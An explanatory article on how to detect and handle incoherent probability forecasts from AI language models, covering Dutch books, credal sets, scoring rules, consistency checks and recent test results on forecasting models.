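# Credal sets or point probabilities: what to do when an AI forecaster's numbers are incoherent

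## Coherent, incoherent and imprecise probabilities

A probability forecast assigns an event a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades, and more recently people have begun to get them from large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, on questions about elections, wars and interest rates. The probabilities of related events have to fit together. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. A language model that answers each question separately can break such rules. Its overseer, the person who relies on its forecasts and has to check them, must then decide what to do with numbers that cannot all be right.

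Stated probabilities are *coherent* if at least one probability distribution could produce them all, and *incoherent* otherwise. For example, an overseer asks a model for the probability that parliament will pass the budget by the end of March, and it answers 0.6. In a fresh conversation, she asks for the probability that parliament will not pass it by then, and it answers 0.5. These answers are incoherent because they add up to 1.1, and a probability distribution divides a total of exactly 1 among the possible outcomes.

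### Probability as a fair price

The usual explanation of what is wrong with such a pair uses betting. Suppose a ticket pays 1 euro if the budget passes and nothing otherwise. A person's probability that the budget will pass is her fair price for the ticket, the price at which she is equally willing to buy or sell it. Quaeghebeur's lectures *Imprecise probability foundations* (2026) set this up as a game. The subject, who has agreed in advance to trade either way, names a fair price for each ticket, and a bookmaker then decides who buys and who sells.

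To avoid a certain loss, the subject must set prices that follow the ordinary rules of probability. Her prices cannot be negative, because she would then pay the bookmaker to take a ticket that can never cost her anything. A ticket on "February" and a ticket on "March" together pay the same as a ticket on "February or March", so their prices must add up to the price of that ticket. A ticket on something certain is worth exactly 1 euro, so at any other price the bookmaker can make a sure profit by buying or selling it.

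Now let the overseer adopt the model's two answers as her own prices. A bettor sells her both tickets:

| | Budget passes | Budget does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on passing, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Ticket on not passing, bought for 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Her total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

She pays 1.10 euros and collects 1 euro whatever parliament does. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that makes that person lose money whatever happens. If the answers had been 0.4 and 0.5, the bettor would have bought both tickets from her for 0.90 euros, and she would have owed him 1 euro. Few overseers take bets on a chatbot's answers, but incoherent probabilities can also waste money outside betting. For example, a ministry that faces two equally costly outcomes, and sets money aside for each in proportion to the original answers, which sum to 1.1, ties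 up 110 per cent of the most it could need.

Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that coherence is equivalent to safety from Dutch books. For any finite list of events with a stated price for each, either some probability distribution yields all the prices or some combination of bets at those prices loses in every possible case, but never both. This result is different from his theorem on exchangeable sequences, which is also often called "de Finetti's theorem".

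The easy half of the proof shows that if a distribution yields the prices, no combination of tickets traded at them always loses. Each ticket has an average gain of zero under that distribution, so every combination does too, but a combination that always lost would have an average gain below zero.

The other half uses geometry. The values of the two budget tickets form the pair (1, 0) if the budget passes and (0, 1) if it does not. The coherent price pairs are the points on the straight segment between these two, where both prices are non-negative and add up to 1. The point (0.6, 0.5) lies off the segment. Whenever a point lies outside the region that the possible outcomes span, a straight line (or a plane, if there are more tickets) can separate the point from the region, and the direction at right angles to that line or plane gives the stakes of a Dutch book. In this case, the stakes are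 one ticket of each kind.

Coherent probabilities can still be implausible. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of a forecaster who puts 8 per cent on Russia invading some European country other than Ukraine, and 7 per cent on Russia invading Austria. The pair is coherent because Austria is one such country and 7 is less than 8, but it implies that if Russia invades any of these countries, there is a seven in eight chance that Austria is among them. FutureSearch adds that the strongest current agents rarely fail simple coherence checks outright, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, likewise says they have learned that probabilities add to 100 per cent. Both have a stake in the business, since FutureSearch builds AI forecasters and de Neufville works with the forecasting company Preseen. If they are right, someone overseeing a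 good system will less often see 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its negation than contradictions spread over several related questions.

### Credal sets

In the betting game, the subject must name one price at which she will either buy or sell the ticket. Someone who knows little about an event may prefer to buy only at 0.2 or less, sell only at 0.7 or more, and make no trade at prices in between. She misses some trades this way, but the gap does not expose her to a Dutch book.

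A set of probability distributions can represent such an opinion where one distribution cannot. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a *credal set*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens it to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. The smallest probability that any member gives to an event is the event's *lower probability*, the largest is its *upper probability*, and the range between them is its *probability interval*. In betting terms, the lower probability is the highest price at which the subject would buy a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell it.

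The encyclopedia illustrates this with an urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. Someone is about to draw one marble. Red has probability 1/3 in every member of the credal set. If the urn holds *k* blue marbles, blue has probability *k*/90 and yellow (60 − *k*)/90, where *k* can be anything from 0 to 60. (Theorists usually also include all mixtures of these members, which makes the set convex and here fills the gaps between the 61 possible compositions.) Blue therefore has lower probability 0 and upper probability 2/3, and so does yellow. "Not blue" has lower probability 1/3, because the thirty red marbles are not blue. An event's upper probability and the lower probability of its negation always add up to 1, as 2/3 and 1/3 do here.

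Replacing the set with intervals loses some information. Every member of the set gives "blue or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3, so raising the probability of blue lowers that of yellow by the same amount. Someone who saw only the two intervals would not know this.

*Imprecision* is the difference between upper and lower probability, which is zero for red and 2/3 for blue. Without the information about the red marbles, any mix of the three colours would be possible, and the credal set would be *vacuous*, meaning that it contains every distribution over them. Each colour would then have the interval from 0 to 1, and we could be sure only that the marble will be one of the three colours.

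The idea is much older than the current terms for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared, and the statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities can be placed only within an interval of values. Levi had a different motive from the 1970s on. He thought that a person who knew her own mind perfectly might still decline to name a number because the evidence did not justify one. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave the field its name and most of its formal theory.

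A probability interval differs from the confidence intervals reported with opinion polls, though the two look alike. A 95 per cent confidence interval is calculated from a sample by a method that, over many samples, produces intervals containing the true value about 95 per cent of the time. Quaeghebeur compares two coins, one that landed heads once in two flips and one that landed heads a million times in two million. The best estimate of the chance of heads is one half for both. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance runs from about 0.01 to 0.99 for the first coin and from 0.4993 to 0.5007 for the second.

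Nobody has drawn a marble from the urn yet, so there is no sample and a confidence level does not apply. The limits 0 and 2/3 follow from the description of the urn and hold without exception. An analyst may build a credal set from a confidence interval by including every chance of heads inside it, but that is a further decision. If she chose a 99 per cent interval instead of a 95 per cent one, the same flips would give her a wider set.

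A credal set assigns no weights to the probabilities in it, so the interval is not a distribution over probabilities either. Suppose someone considers all 61 compositions of the urn equally likely. Her probability for blue is then the average, 30/90, which gives a single fair price of 1/3, the same as for red. Other weights on the compositions would give other averages, anywhere from 0 to 2/3, but each choice of weights gives a single probability for the next draw. Without weights, the middle of the interval is no more probable than its ends, and an adviser who reports the midpoint as a "best guess" is adding her own opinion.

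The urn example is misleading in one respect, because an urn has a true composition that anyone could learn by counting the marbles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Levi and Walley both distinguished ignorance of a correct probability from opinion that is itself indeterminate. The budget vote has nothing equivalent to the urn's composition, and an interval for it need not contain an unknown correct probability.

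### Contradiction, miscalibration and imprecision

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70 per cent of the events to which it gives 0.7 occur. Miscalibration, incoherence and imprecision are easy to confuse. Probabilities are incoherent if they are inconsistent with one another. They are imprecise if the forecaster gives a range because the evidence supports no single number, which may be the right thing to do.

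A forecaster can be precise, coherent or calibrated without being the other two. If it rains in a town on three days in ten, and a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for a dry day every day, her numbers are precise and coherent but badly miscalibrated.

An example of incoherence without miscalibration is harder to construct. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 for rain on each of 100 wet-season days and 0.4 for rain on each of 100 dry-season days. Asked separately, she gives 0.5 for no rain on all 200 days. It rains on 60 of the wet-season days and 40 of the dry-season days, so her forecasts of 0.6 come true 60 per cent of the time and her forecasts of 0.4 come true 40 per cent of the time. Her forecasts of 0.5 come true on 40 wet-season days and 60 dry-season days, which is half the total. She is perfectly calibrated, yet she is open to a Dutch book every day. An overseer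 who looks only at a calibration chart can therefore miss incoherence altogether.

For imprecision alone, the urn will do. The interval from 0 to 2/3 for blue contradicts nothing else in the credal set, and if people draw marbles and put them back all day, the long-run share of blue will fall inside it whatever the composition. (Bounds can clash as well: with lower probabilities of 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its negation, no distribution satisfies both, and the bounds incur *sure loss*.)

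An overseer can infer little about the amount of imprecision from the amount of incoherence, or vice versa. A model asked about the urn might well return 1/3 for blue and 2/3 for "not blue", which are coherent because they sum to 1, although the evidence leaves blue's probability open over a range 2/3 wide.

A forecaster can be coherent and calibrated without being useful. FutureSearch points out that an agent that answered 50 per cent to every question would be perfectly consistent but worthless. In fact, it would be consistent only on a simple yes-or-no question and its negation. If it gave each of three rival candidates a 50 per cent chance of winning, the chances would add up to 150 per cent.

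### Scores, and how AI forecasters do on them

To tell a useful forecaster from that one, we need a score that also rewards confidence in the right place. The most common is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, while always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a score of 0.102 for the best language model of October 2025. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.017 lower.

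The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting honestly. If she believes *p* and reports *q*, her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

and this is smallest when *q* = *p*. Plain distance from the outcome lacks the property. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 if she reports 0.6 and only 0.40 if she reports 1, so the rule pays her to exaggerate.

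By such measures, AI forecasters have become hard to distinguish from the best human forecasters. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes the typical system as a leading general model inside a program that takes it through a long research process. Founders of start-ups told him of large trading profits, and Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents the probabilities of three commercial systems alongside those of experts and a forecasting community. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reports that in October the best system scored 68.8 on the benchmark's index, against 68.9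 for superforecasters, 62.8 for ordinary people and 50 for always answering 50 per cent. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. However, the superforecasters answered different questions, in 2024, and *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, objects to that frozen baseline. A contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus is not open to this objection. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported on 1 December that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots there by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant, though professionals took the top four individual places. The researchers whom Alexander consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?).

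Even if the forecaster scores well on average, the overseer still has to decide what to do about its two numbers for the budget vote. She can *repair* them by replacing them with nearby coherent ones, such as 0.55 and 0.45. She can *discard* them, on the grounds that answers which shift with the wording carry too little information about parliament. Or she can *represent the opinion as imprecise* by reporting the credal set of all distributions that put the chance of passage between 0.5 (1 minus the other answer) and 0.6 (the direct answer). That interval is only 0.1 wide, and its width comes from a disagreement between two phrasings, which may have nothing to do with how much anyone could know about the vote.

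## How to test a model's forecasts for incoherence, and what tests have found

The overseer discovered the contradiction in the budget forecasts because she happened to ask about the negation. A coherence test looks for such contradictions deliberately and asks more questions. The tester picks a group of logically related events, asks the model for the probability of each in a fresh conversation, lists the possible combinations of outcomes, and calculates how far the answers are from the nearest coherent set of probabilities. The tester doesn't have to wait for the outcomes, so the method works for forecasts about 2036 as well as about next week.

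The conversations have to be fresh because a model that can see its earlier answer can subtract it from 1. Fresh conversations also match ordinary use, where different people ask related questions and never compare the replies. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving the model one role for the whole test, since it is unclear whether a model told to play two different characters should give matching probabilities. But Andrews does count it as a violation if two descriptions of the same event get different probabilities.

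### Which questions to ask

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten rules that a tester can check. The table gives the main ones, where F(A) is the probability the forecaster states for A.

| Check | What the tester asks about | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; B, which is A in other words | F(A) = F(B) |
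| Consequence | A; B, where A implies B | F(A) ≤ F(B) |
| Conjunction | A; B; A and B | max(F(A) + F(B) − 1, 0) ≤ F(A and B) ≤ min(F(A), F(B)) |
| Disjunction | A; B; A or B | max(F(A), F(B)) ≤ F(A or B) ≤ min(1, F(A) + F(B)) |
| Conditional | A; B given A; A and B | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) |
| Total probability | A; B; A given B; A given not B | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not B) × (1 − F(B)) |

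The lower limit in the conjunction check is the least obvious. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to the budget passing and 0.7 to the prime minister staying in office until summer. The chance that at least one of these fails to happen is at most 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the chance that both happen is at least 0.3. Both happening also cannot be likelier than the budget passing alone, so any answer from 0.3 to 0.6 passes the check.

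The total-probability check compares a model's direct answer with the probability the tester calculates from its answers about separate cases. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies the check to frontier models, using any number of competing explanations instead of just B and its negation. If a model fails, its answers depend on how the question is broken down.

A set of answers can pass every check on pairs of events and still be incoherent. The forecaster who gives each of three rival candidates a 50 per cent chance of winning is again an example, if she correctly gives zero to any two of them both winning. Each pair passes the conjunction check, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 is zero. The contradiction appears only when we add up all three candidates' chances, which come to 150 per cent.

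### The most a bettor could win

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) therefore measure the incoherence of the whole set of answers at once. They calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at the model's probabilities.

Suppose there are *n* events, and the model gives event *i* the probability *pᵢ*. The tester lists the *m* possible joint outcomes, the finest distinctions that the events make between them. She then fills in a table *M* in which *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it does not. A bettor who buys *bᵢ* tickets on event *i* pays *bᵢpᵢ* and collects *bᵢ* if it happens, so in outcome *j* he gains *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*). A negative *bᵢ* means that he sells. He chooses his stakes to make his gain in the worst outcome as large as possible:

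arbitrage profit = max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*) ], where Σᵢ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1.

Total stakes are limited because a bettor with a Dutch book could otherwise double his profit by doubling every bet. The largest guaranteed profit cannot be below zero, since he can bet nothing, and by de Finetti's theorem it is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. Andrews points out that a set of answers that passes this test will therefore pass any other coherence test applied to it.

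In the budget example, the bettor won 0.10 euros by selling two tickets. With a total stake of 1, he would win half as much, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the calculation with a stock's return on the next trading day, *z*, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave these probabilities:

| Event | Stated probability | Bettor's stake | Nearest coherent value |
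|---|---|---|---|
| *z* from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buys 1/3 | 0.4111 |
| *z* from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buys 1/3 | 0.3944 |
| *z* from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sells 1/3 | 0.8056 |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to its probability, 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a ticket on each narrow range and sells one on the wide range. Each ticket pays a third of a unit if *z* falls in its range, so he pays 0.7833/3 and receives 0.8167/3, gaining 0.0111 before the market opens. He keeps that gain whatever *z* turns out to be, because if *z* falls in either narrow range, he collects a third of a unit on one ticket and owes the same amount on the ticket he sold, and if it falls elsewhere, no ticket pays.

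The last column of the table shows another way to arrive at 0.0111. The two parts add up to 0.0334 less than the whole. Dividing the correction equally means raising each part and lowering the whole by a third of 0.0334. Any other division would move at least one answer further.

This equality holds in general. The arbitrage profit is the smallest number *d* such that somebody could make all the answers coherent without changing any of them by more than *d*. In the language of linear programming, finding the smallest adjustment is the *dual* of finding the best bets:

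arbitrage profit = min over π of [ max over *i* of |Σⱼ *Mᵢⱼπⱼ* − *pᵢ*| ],

where π is a probability distribution over the outcomes and Σⱼ *Mᵢⱼπⱼ* is the probability it gives to event *i*.

One direction follows from the bettor's average gain. For any coherent probabilities *q*, this average is Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) under the distribution that yields *q*. His stakes total at most 1, so the average is no larger than the biggest gap between a *qᵢ* and its *pᵢ*. A guaranteed profit can't exceed an average gain, so no Dutch book earns more than the largest adjustment, whichever coherent *q* we chose. The other direction follows from the minimax theorem of game theory, which implies that the bettor does equally well whether he sets his stakes before or after an opponent picks the distribution. If he sets them afterwards, he puts everything on the event with the biggest gap and earns exactly that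 gap. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a similar short proof and traces the result to Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and De Bona and Finger in 2015.

Because of this result, an overseer can read the profit in percentage points without thinking about bets. If the profit is 0.05, at least one answer is five points or more from its value in the nearest coherent set. She cannot tell from the profit which answers are wrong.

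The calculation is quick once the list of outcomes exists, but the list can be very long. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a billion joint outcomes. Dragonevskiy notes that checking coherence in full is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A tester can still check every group of up to three or four events, and in a large collection of forecasts that may be the best a tester can do.

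### Measures that react more strongly near 0 and 1

A contradiction of ten percentage points yields the same arbitrage profit wherever it occurs on the probability scale. Answers of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation sum to 0.90, and they also yield a profit of 0.05. But the negation's probability is 0.01 according to the direct answer and 0.11 when calculated as 1 minus 0.89, an elevenfold difference. If the negation is a reactor accident, an overseer will care more about this contradiction than about the one over the budget.

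Paleka and colleagues use a measure that separates the two cases. They imagine the model's probabilities as opening prices in a market whose automated market maker changes the price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *p′* earns log *p′* − log *p* if the event happens, and log(1 − *p′*) − log(1 − *p*) if it does not. These payments come from the logarithmic scoring rule, a proper scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The measure is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by moving the prices to coherent values. For an event and its negation it comes to

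−2 log( √[F(A)(1 − F(not A))] + √[(1 − F(A))F(not A)] ).

For the budget forecasts, the trader moves the price of passage from 0.60 to about 0.55 and the price of failure from 0.50 to about 0.45, and gains 0.010 whether the budget passes or fails. For the pair 0.89 and 0.01, the formula gives 0.057, nearly six times as much. The measure can also be applied to conditional questions, which Andrews and Sarkar's linear program leaves out. Paleka and colleagues treat a bet on "B given A" as void if A does not happen.

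Their other measure starts from the idea that small contradictions may be harmless noise. An election model that gives a candidate 48 per cent on one run and 50 per cent on the next is not worthless. They picture an ideal forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurred. Even her numbers would not fit together exactly. For an event and its negation, they divide the size of the contradiction by the spread that such sampling would produce:

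|F(A) + F(not A) − 1| / √[F(A)(1 − F(A)) + F(not A)(1 − F(not A)) + 0.001].

They count a result above 0.129 as a violation, because sampling noise alone would produce one that high only about one time in a hundred. They call this the frequentist measure.

| Stated probabilities | Arbitrage profit | Logarithmic market | Frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

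The cut-off for the logarithmic measure is 0.01, so the budget forecasts narrowly fail on both measures. A tester could reasonably choose a different cut-off, which would change the share of forecasts that fail. Arbitrage profit is easier to explain to someone who has to act on the forecasts. I don't expect the choice of measure to matter much for events of middling probability, but the logarithmic measure is better for rare disasters.

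### Fifteen models and a hundred trading days

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models on forecasting stock returns. They drew 50 trading days at random between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 "stock-days". They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked it to forecast the next day's return. They divided returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can form 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones, and they asked about each event in a separate session. Across all variants of the experiment, they collected 365,100 answers.

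The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, so on a typical stock-day someone could have made its 14 answers coherent by moving each one by at most about a fifth of a percentage point. The profit was at least half a point on 15 of the 100 stock-days and at least a full point on six. Few overseers would worry about incoherence this small, though rounding cannot explain it, because the models gave four decimal places.

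Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.1994. On a typical stock-day, at least one of its answers had to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. The other thirteen models fell in between, including far newer and more capable systems such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so general ability does not guarantee coherence.

Accuracy varied much less than profits, which differed by a factor of about a hundred. The average Brier scores all lay between 0.1966 and 0.2157, partly because daily returns are so hard to predict that no forecaster could do much better. The Brier score is also insensitive to small errors because it squares them. An error of five percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the expected score.

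Even so, the two measures put the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). Arbitrage profit also separated the models more clearly, with 101 of the 105 possible pairs differing by more than chance could readily explain, compared with 32 for Brier scores. Unlike arbitrage profit, a Brier score depends partly on what the market happened to do on those days. Some of the newer models may also have learned about those days in training, which would make their Brier scores misleadingly good.

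The researchers used only GPT-OSS-120B for the rest of their experiments. They had picked it because early trials on other data suggested it was unusually coherent, so the effects below may differ in size for other models.

The model did worse when questions tied two stocks or several days together. In one experiment, it saw the returns of both stocks and gave probabilities for the ranges of each stock alone and for all 16 combinations of those ranges. Including the combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic experiment. But adding events to a set can never lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new ones. The researchers therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four events about one stock and four combinations. The combinations together made up one of the single-stock events in the "linked" sets but not in the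 "dispersed" sets. In the two-stock experiment, profits were about 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.002.

Averaging five answers to each question reduced the profit only slightly, because 95 per cent of answers were the same all five times. An overseer who gets the same answer to a repeated question learns almost nothing about whether it is consistent with the model's answers to other questions.

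The model's answers were more coherent when one query included both an event and its complement. When a query included all 14 events, the contradictions shrank to about what rounding would produce. Pairing loosely related events made the answers less coherent, so grouping alone did not help. Someone who can ask all her questions together can benefit from this, but a tester who does the same could easily miss the problem, because the model may still contradict itself when users ask the questions separately.

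Giving the model a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range improved coherence, but telling it to make that count and start from it made coherence much worse. Naming the company raised the profit a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot, which is a concern for forecasting systems that collect news before they answer.

The researchers also added irrelevant remarks from the person asking. Most of the seven remarks increased incoherence, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a comment that the asker's phone battery was at 70 per cent. An expression of optimism and an amateur's guess that the probability was around 70 per cent increased it most, and the largest increases were about tenfold. Information should move the probabilities of an event and its complement in opposite directions, but a remark that pulls every answer towards 70 per cent raises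 both. So even if a hunch about a stock carries some information, that would not justify the added incoherence.

Finally, Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for next-day forecasts. Nobody can score the long-range forecasts for accuracy yet.

### Failure rates on questions about world events

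The linear program suits stock returns because the events are numerical ranges, but overseers more often want forecasts about subjects like politics or technology. Paleka and colleagues ran the first large test of such forecasts in 2024. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. GPT-4o combined these into groups for the ten checks. The researchers also scored how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid combining unrelated ones, such as SpaceX's value and the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Most forecasters then answered 500 groups of questions for each check.

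The models are now obsolete, but the pattern of failures is still useful. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, exceeded the cut-off of 0.01 on the logarithmic measure this often:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
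| Conjunction | 24% | 23% |

The conditions in the last two rows are inequalities, which answers can satisfy by luck, so the lower rates there do not show that the model understood those relations better. If A implies B, two numbers picked at random will be in the right order half the time, but they will almost never add up to 1.

More recent results suggest that models' forecasts still contain simple contradictions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with a web-search tool on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. For each question they generated a negation, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and a series of events in which each implies the next. For example, winning an election by at least 5 per cent implies winning it by at least 1 per cent.

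The mean squared error on the negation pairs was 0.047. Its square root is 0.22, so the two probabilities typically summed to about 22 percentage points more or less than 1, although a few very large misses can dominate this figure. The typical miss was larger for the sets of rival outcomes, at 47 points. The model did well on the ladders, where the average step went in the wrong direction by less than two points. FutureSearch's claim that the strongest agents rarely fail simple checks may still be true, because GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025 and Yuan and colleagues gave it a single short prompt instead of an elaborate research process. But an overseer who builds her own forecaster from a general model and a search tool should expect failures even on basic checks like negation.

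Models can err in opposite directions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a test that asked two models, in separate questions, how likely each of three labels was to apply to an item. Exactly one label applied, so the probabilities should have added up to 1. Jev's total averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 on 159 of 160 items, while Qwen3.8-27B's averaged 0.71. People's totals also tend to exceed 1, but an overseer cannot assume that every model's will and scale them all down.

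### Why a model can pass or fail misleadingly

A coherent forecaster may be completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. No set of bets at her prices makes money in every conceivable case, but most bettors would expect to profit from trading with her.

Excessive confidence can also hide a model's incoherence from testers. A model that gives 1 to a claim and 0 to its denial passes the negation check whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy measured arbitrage profit in four small models. For Qwen2.5-7B the median was only 0.0001, but the model was almost certain of nearly every answer. When Dragonevskiy compared its answers to the same claims in two formats, yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English, the average profit was 0.064, and it exceeded 0.25 for 13 per cent of the claims. The model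 was consistent about capital cities but not about which of two mountains was higher. A tester who used only one format and reported only the median would have missed these inconsistencies.

The choice of checks can also change the result. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But the same models got the order wrong in 29 to 33 per cent of cases when probabilities should have moved steadily in one direction as some quantity increased. Training can improve one kind of coherence and harm another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reran the checks of Paleka and colleagues on the small model Qwen3-8B before and after training it to forecast. Violations of the conjunction rule fell by 75 per cent on the logarithmic measure, while violations of the negation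 rule rose by 46 per cent. A single coherence score therefore means little unless the tester states which events she used.

Some apparent contradictions are the tester's fault, because her questions do not have the logical relation she intended. "Will parliament reject the budget by the end of March?" looks like the negation of "Will parliament pass the budget by the end of March?", but parliament might not vote by then. Neither event would then happen, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 are coherent. Fine print can have the same effect. One sample question in Paleka and colleagues' paper has a title about landing people on Mars "before 2030", but its detailed rules accept a landing up to the last day of 2030. If the model answers from the title in one call and from the rules in another, its answers can differ by the probability that the first landing happens in 2030.

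In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (July 2026) report that a Qwen model was less confident on the logically easier version of a question 31 per cent of the time. The full questions were factual and took two steps, such as (to make up an example) "In which country was the director of this film born?" The easier version supplies the director's name and asks only for the country of birth. The researchers measured confidence by asking each question 16 times and taking the share of answers that agreed.

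This need not be incoherent. Suppose the model consistently attributes the film to the wrong director but has the right birthplace for that person. It will answer the full question the same way every time. Given the real director's name, it may have to guess. Its confidence is then higher on the full question, and one probability distribution can account for both answers. Matta and colleagues assume that whenever the model's answer to the full question is right, its answer to the easier one is right too. That assumption fails for a model that is wrong about the first step. With only 16 answers to each question, chance will also reverse some close comparisons.

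When Matta and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number, its answers broke the rule on only 4.9 per cent of questions. They attribute the low rate to overconfidence, since nearly all the stated numbers were close to 1. Neither percentage measures how often a model's forecasts contradict each other.

Testers can screen for faulty links between questions. Yuan and colleagues had a language model check their generated questions, and it rejected only one of 1,581 negations but 35 of 404 sets of rival outcomes, which can easily omit a possibility or count one twice. They then read 50 approved groups of each type and found no mistakes, though with samples of that size the true error rate for each type could still be as high as 5.8 per cent. An overseer with a few dozen forecasts can do better by reading every flagged pair, including the rules for settling each question, before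 blaming the model.

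## Finding out why the numbers disagree

Suppose the overseer has read the rules for settling both budget questions and is sure that exactly one of the two events must happen. The contradiction between 0.6 and 0.5 then comes from the model. She needs some idea of how it arose before choosing whether to repair the numbers, discard them or report a credal set.

### Four possible causes

The model's answers may vary at random around a stable estimate. If they scatter around 0.55 for passage and 0.45 for failure, she happened to get a high answer both times. This is *noise*, and the remedy is to ask again, average the answers and correct any small contradiction that remains.

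The wording or context may also shift the answers in the same direction every time. For instance, a question about failure may make the model generate more reasons for failure. Averaging doesn't remove this *distortion*, because repeating the prompt only measures the distorted answer more precisely. She has to change the prompt, or estimate the shift and subtract it, before she repairs the remaining incoherence.

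A third possibility is that the model treats the budget consistently in everything it does but converts its opinion into numbers badly. Two doctors who would order the same tests for a patient may differ in this way, with one putting the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 40. In a case of *mistranslation*, the model's choices are a better guide to its opinion than its numbers are. Moving the numbers to the nearest coherent pair would remove the contradiction but wouldn't correct the faulty conversion.

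The model may also have *no settled estimate* and produce a new number each time from whatever the prompt contains. The average then depends on which prompts the overseer wrote. She should discard the numbers or, if she must report something, use a credal set wide enough to show how little she has learned.

These causes can occur together, and no single test separates them all. Five cheap tests narrow the field:

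| Test | Telling result | Likely cause | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same prompt | Answers scatter, but their averages add up to 1 | Noise | No settled opinion, if the scatter is very wide |
| Paraphrase the question | Each wording has its own stable answer | Distortion | The wordings differ in meaning |
| Ask about related events together | The contradiction disappears | Noise or distortion in the separate conversations | The model fits its second number to its first |
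| Add irrelevant remarks | All answers move the same way | Distortion | No settled opinion, if they move a long way |
| Compare stated probabilities with choices | Choices agree with one another but not with the numbers | Mistranslation | The model misunderstands the bet |
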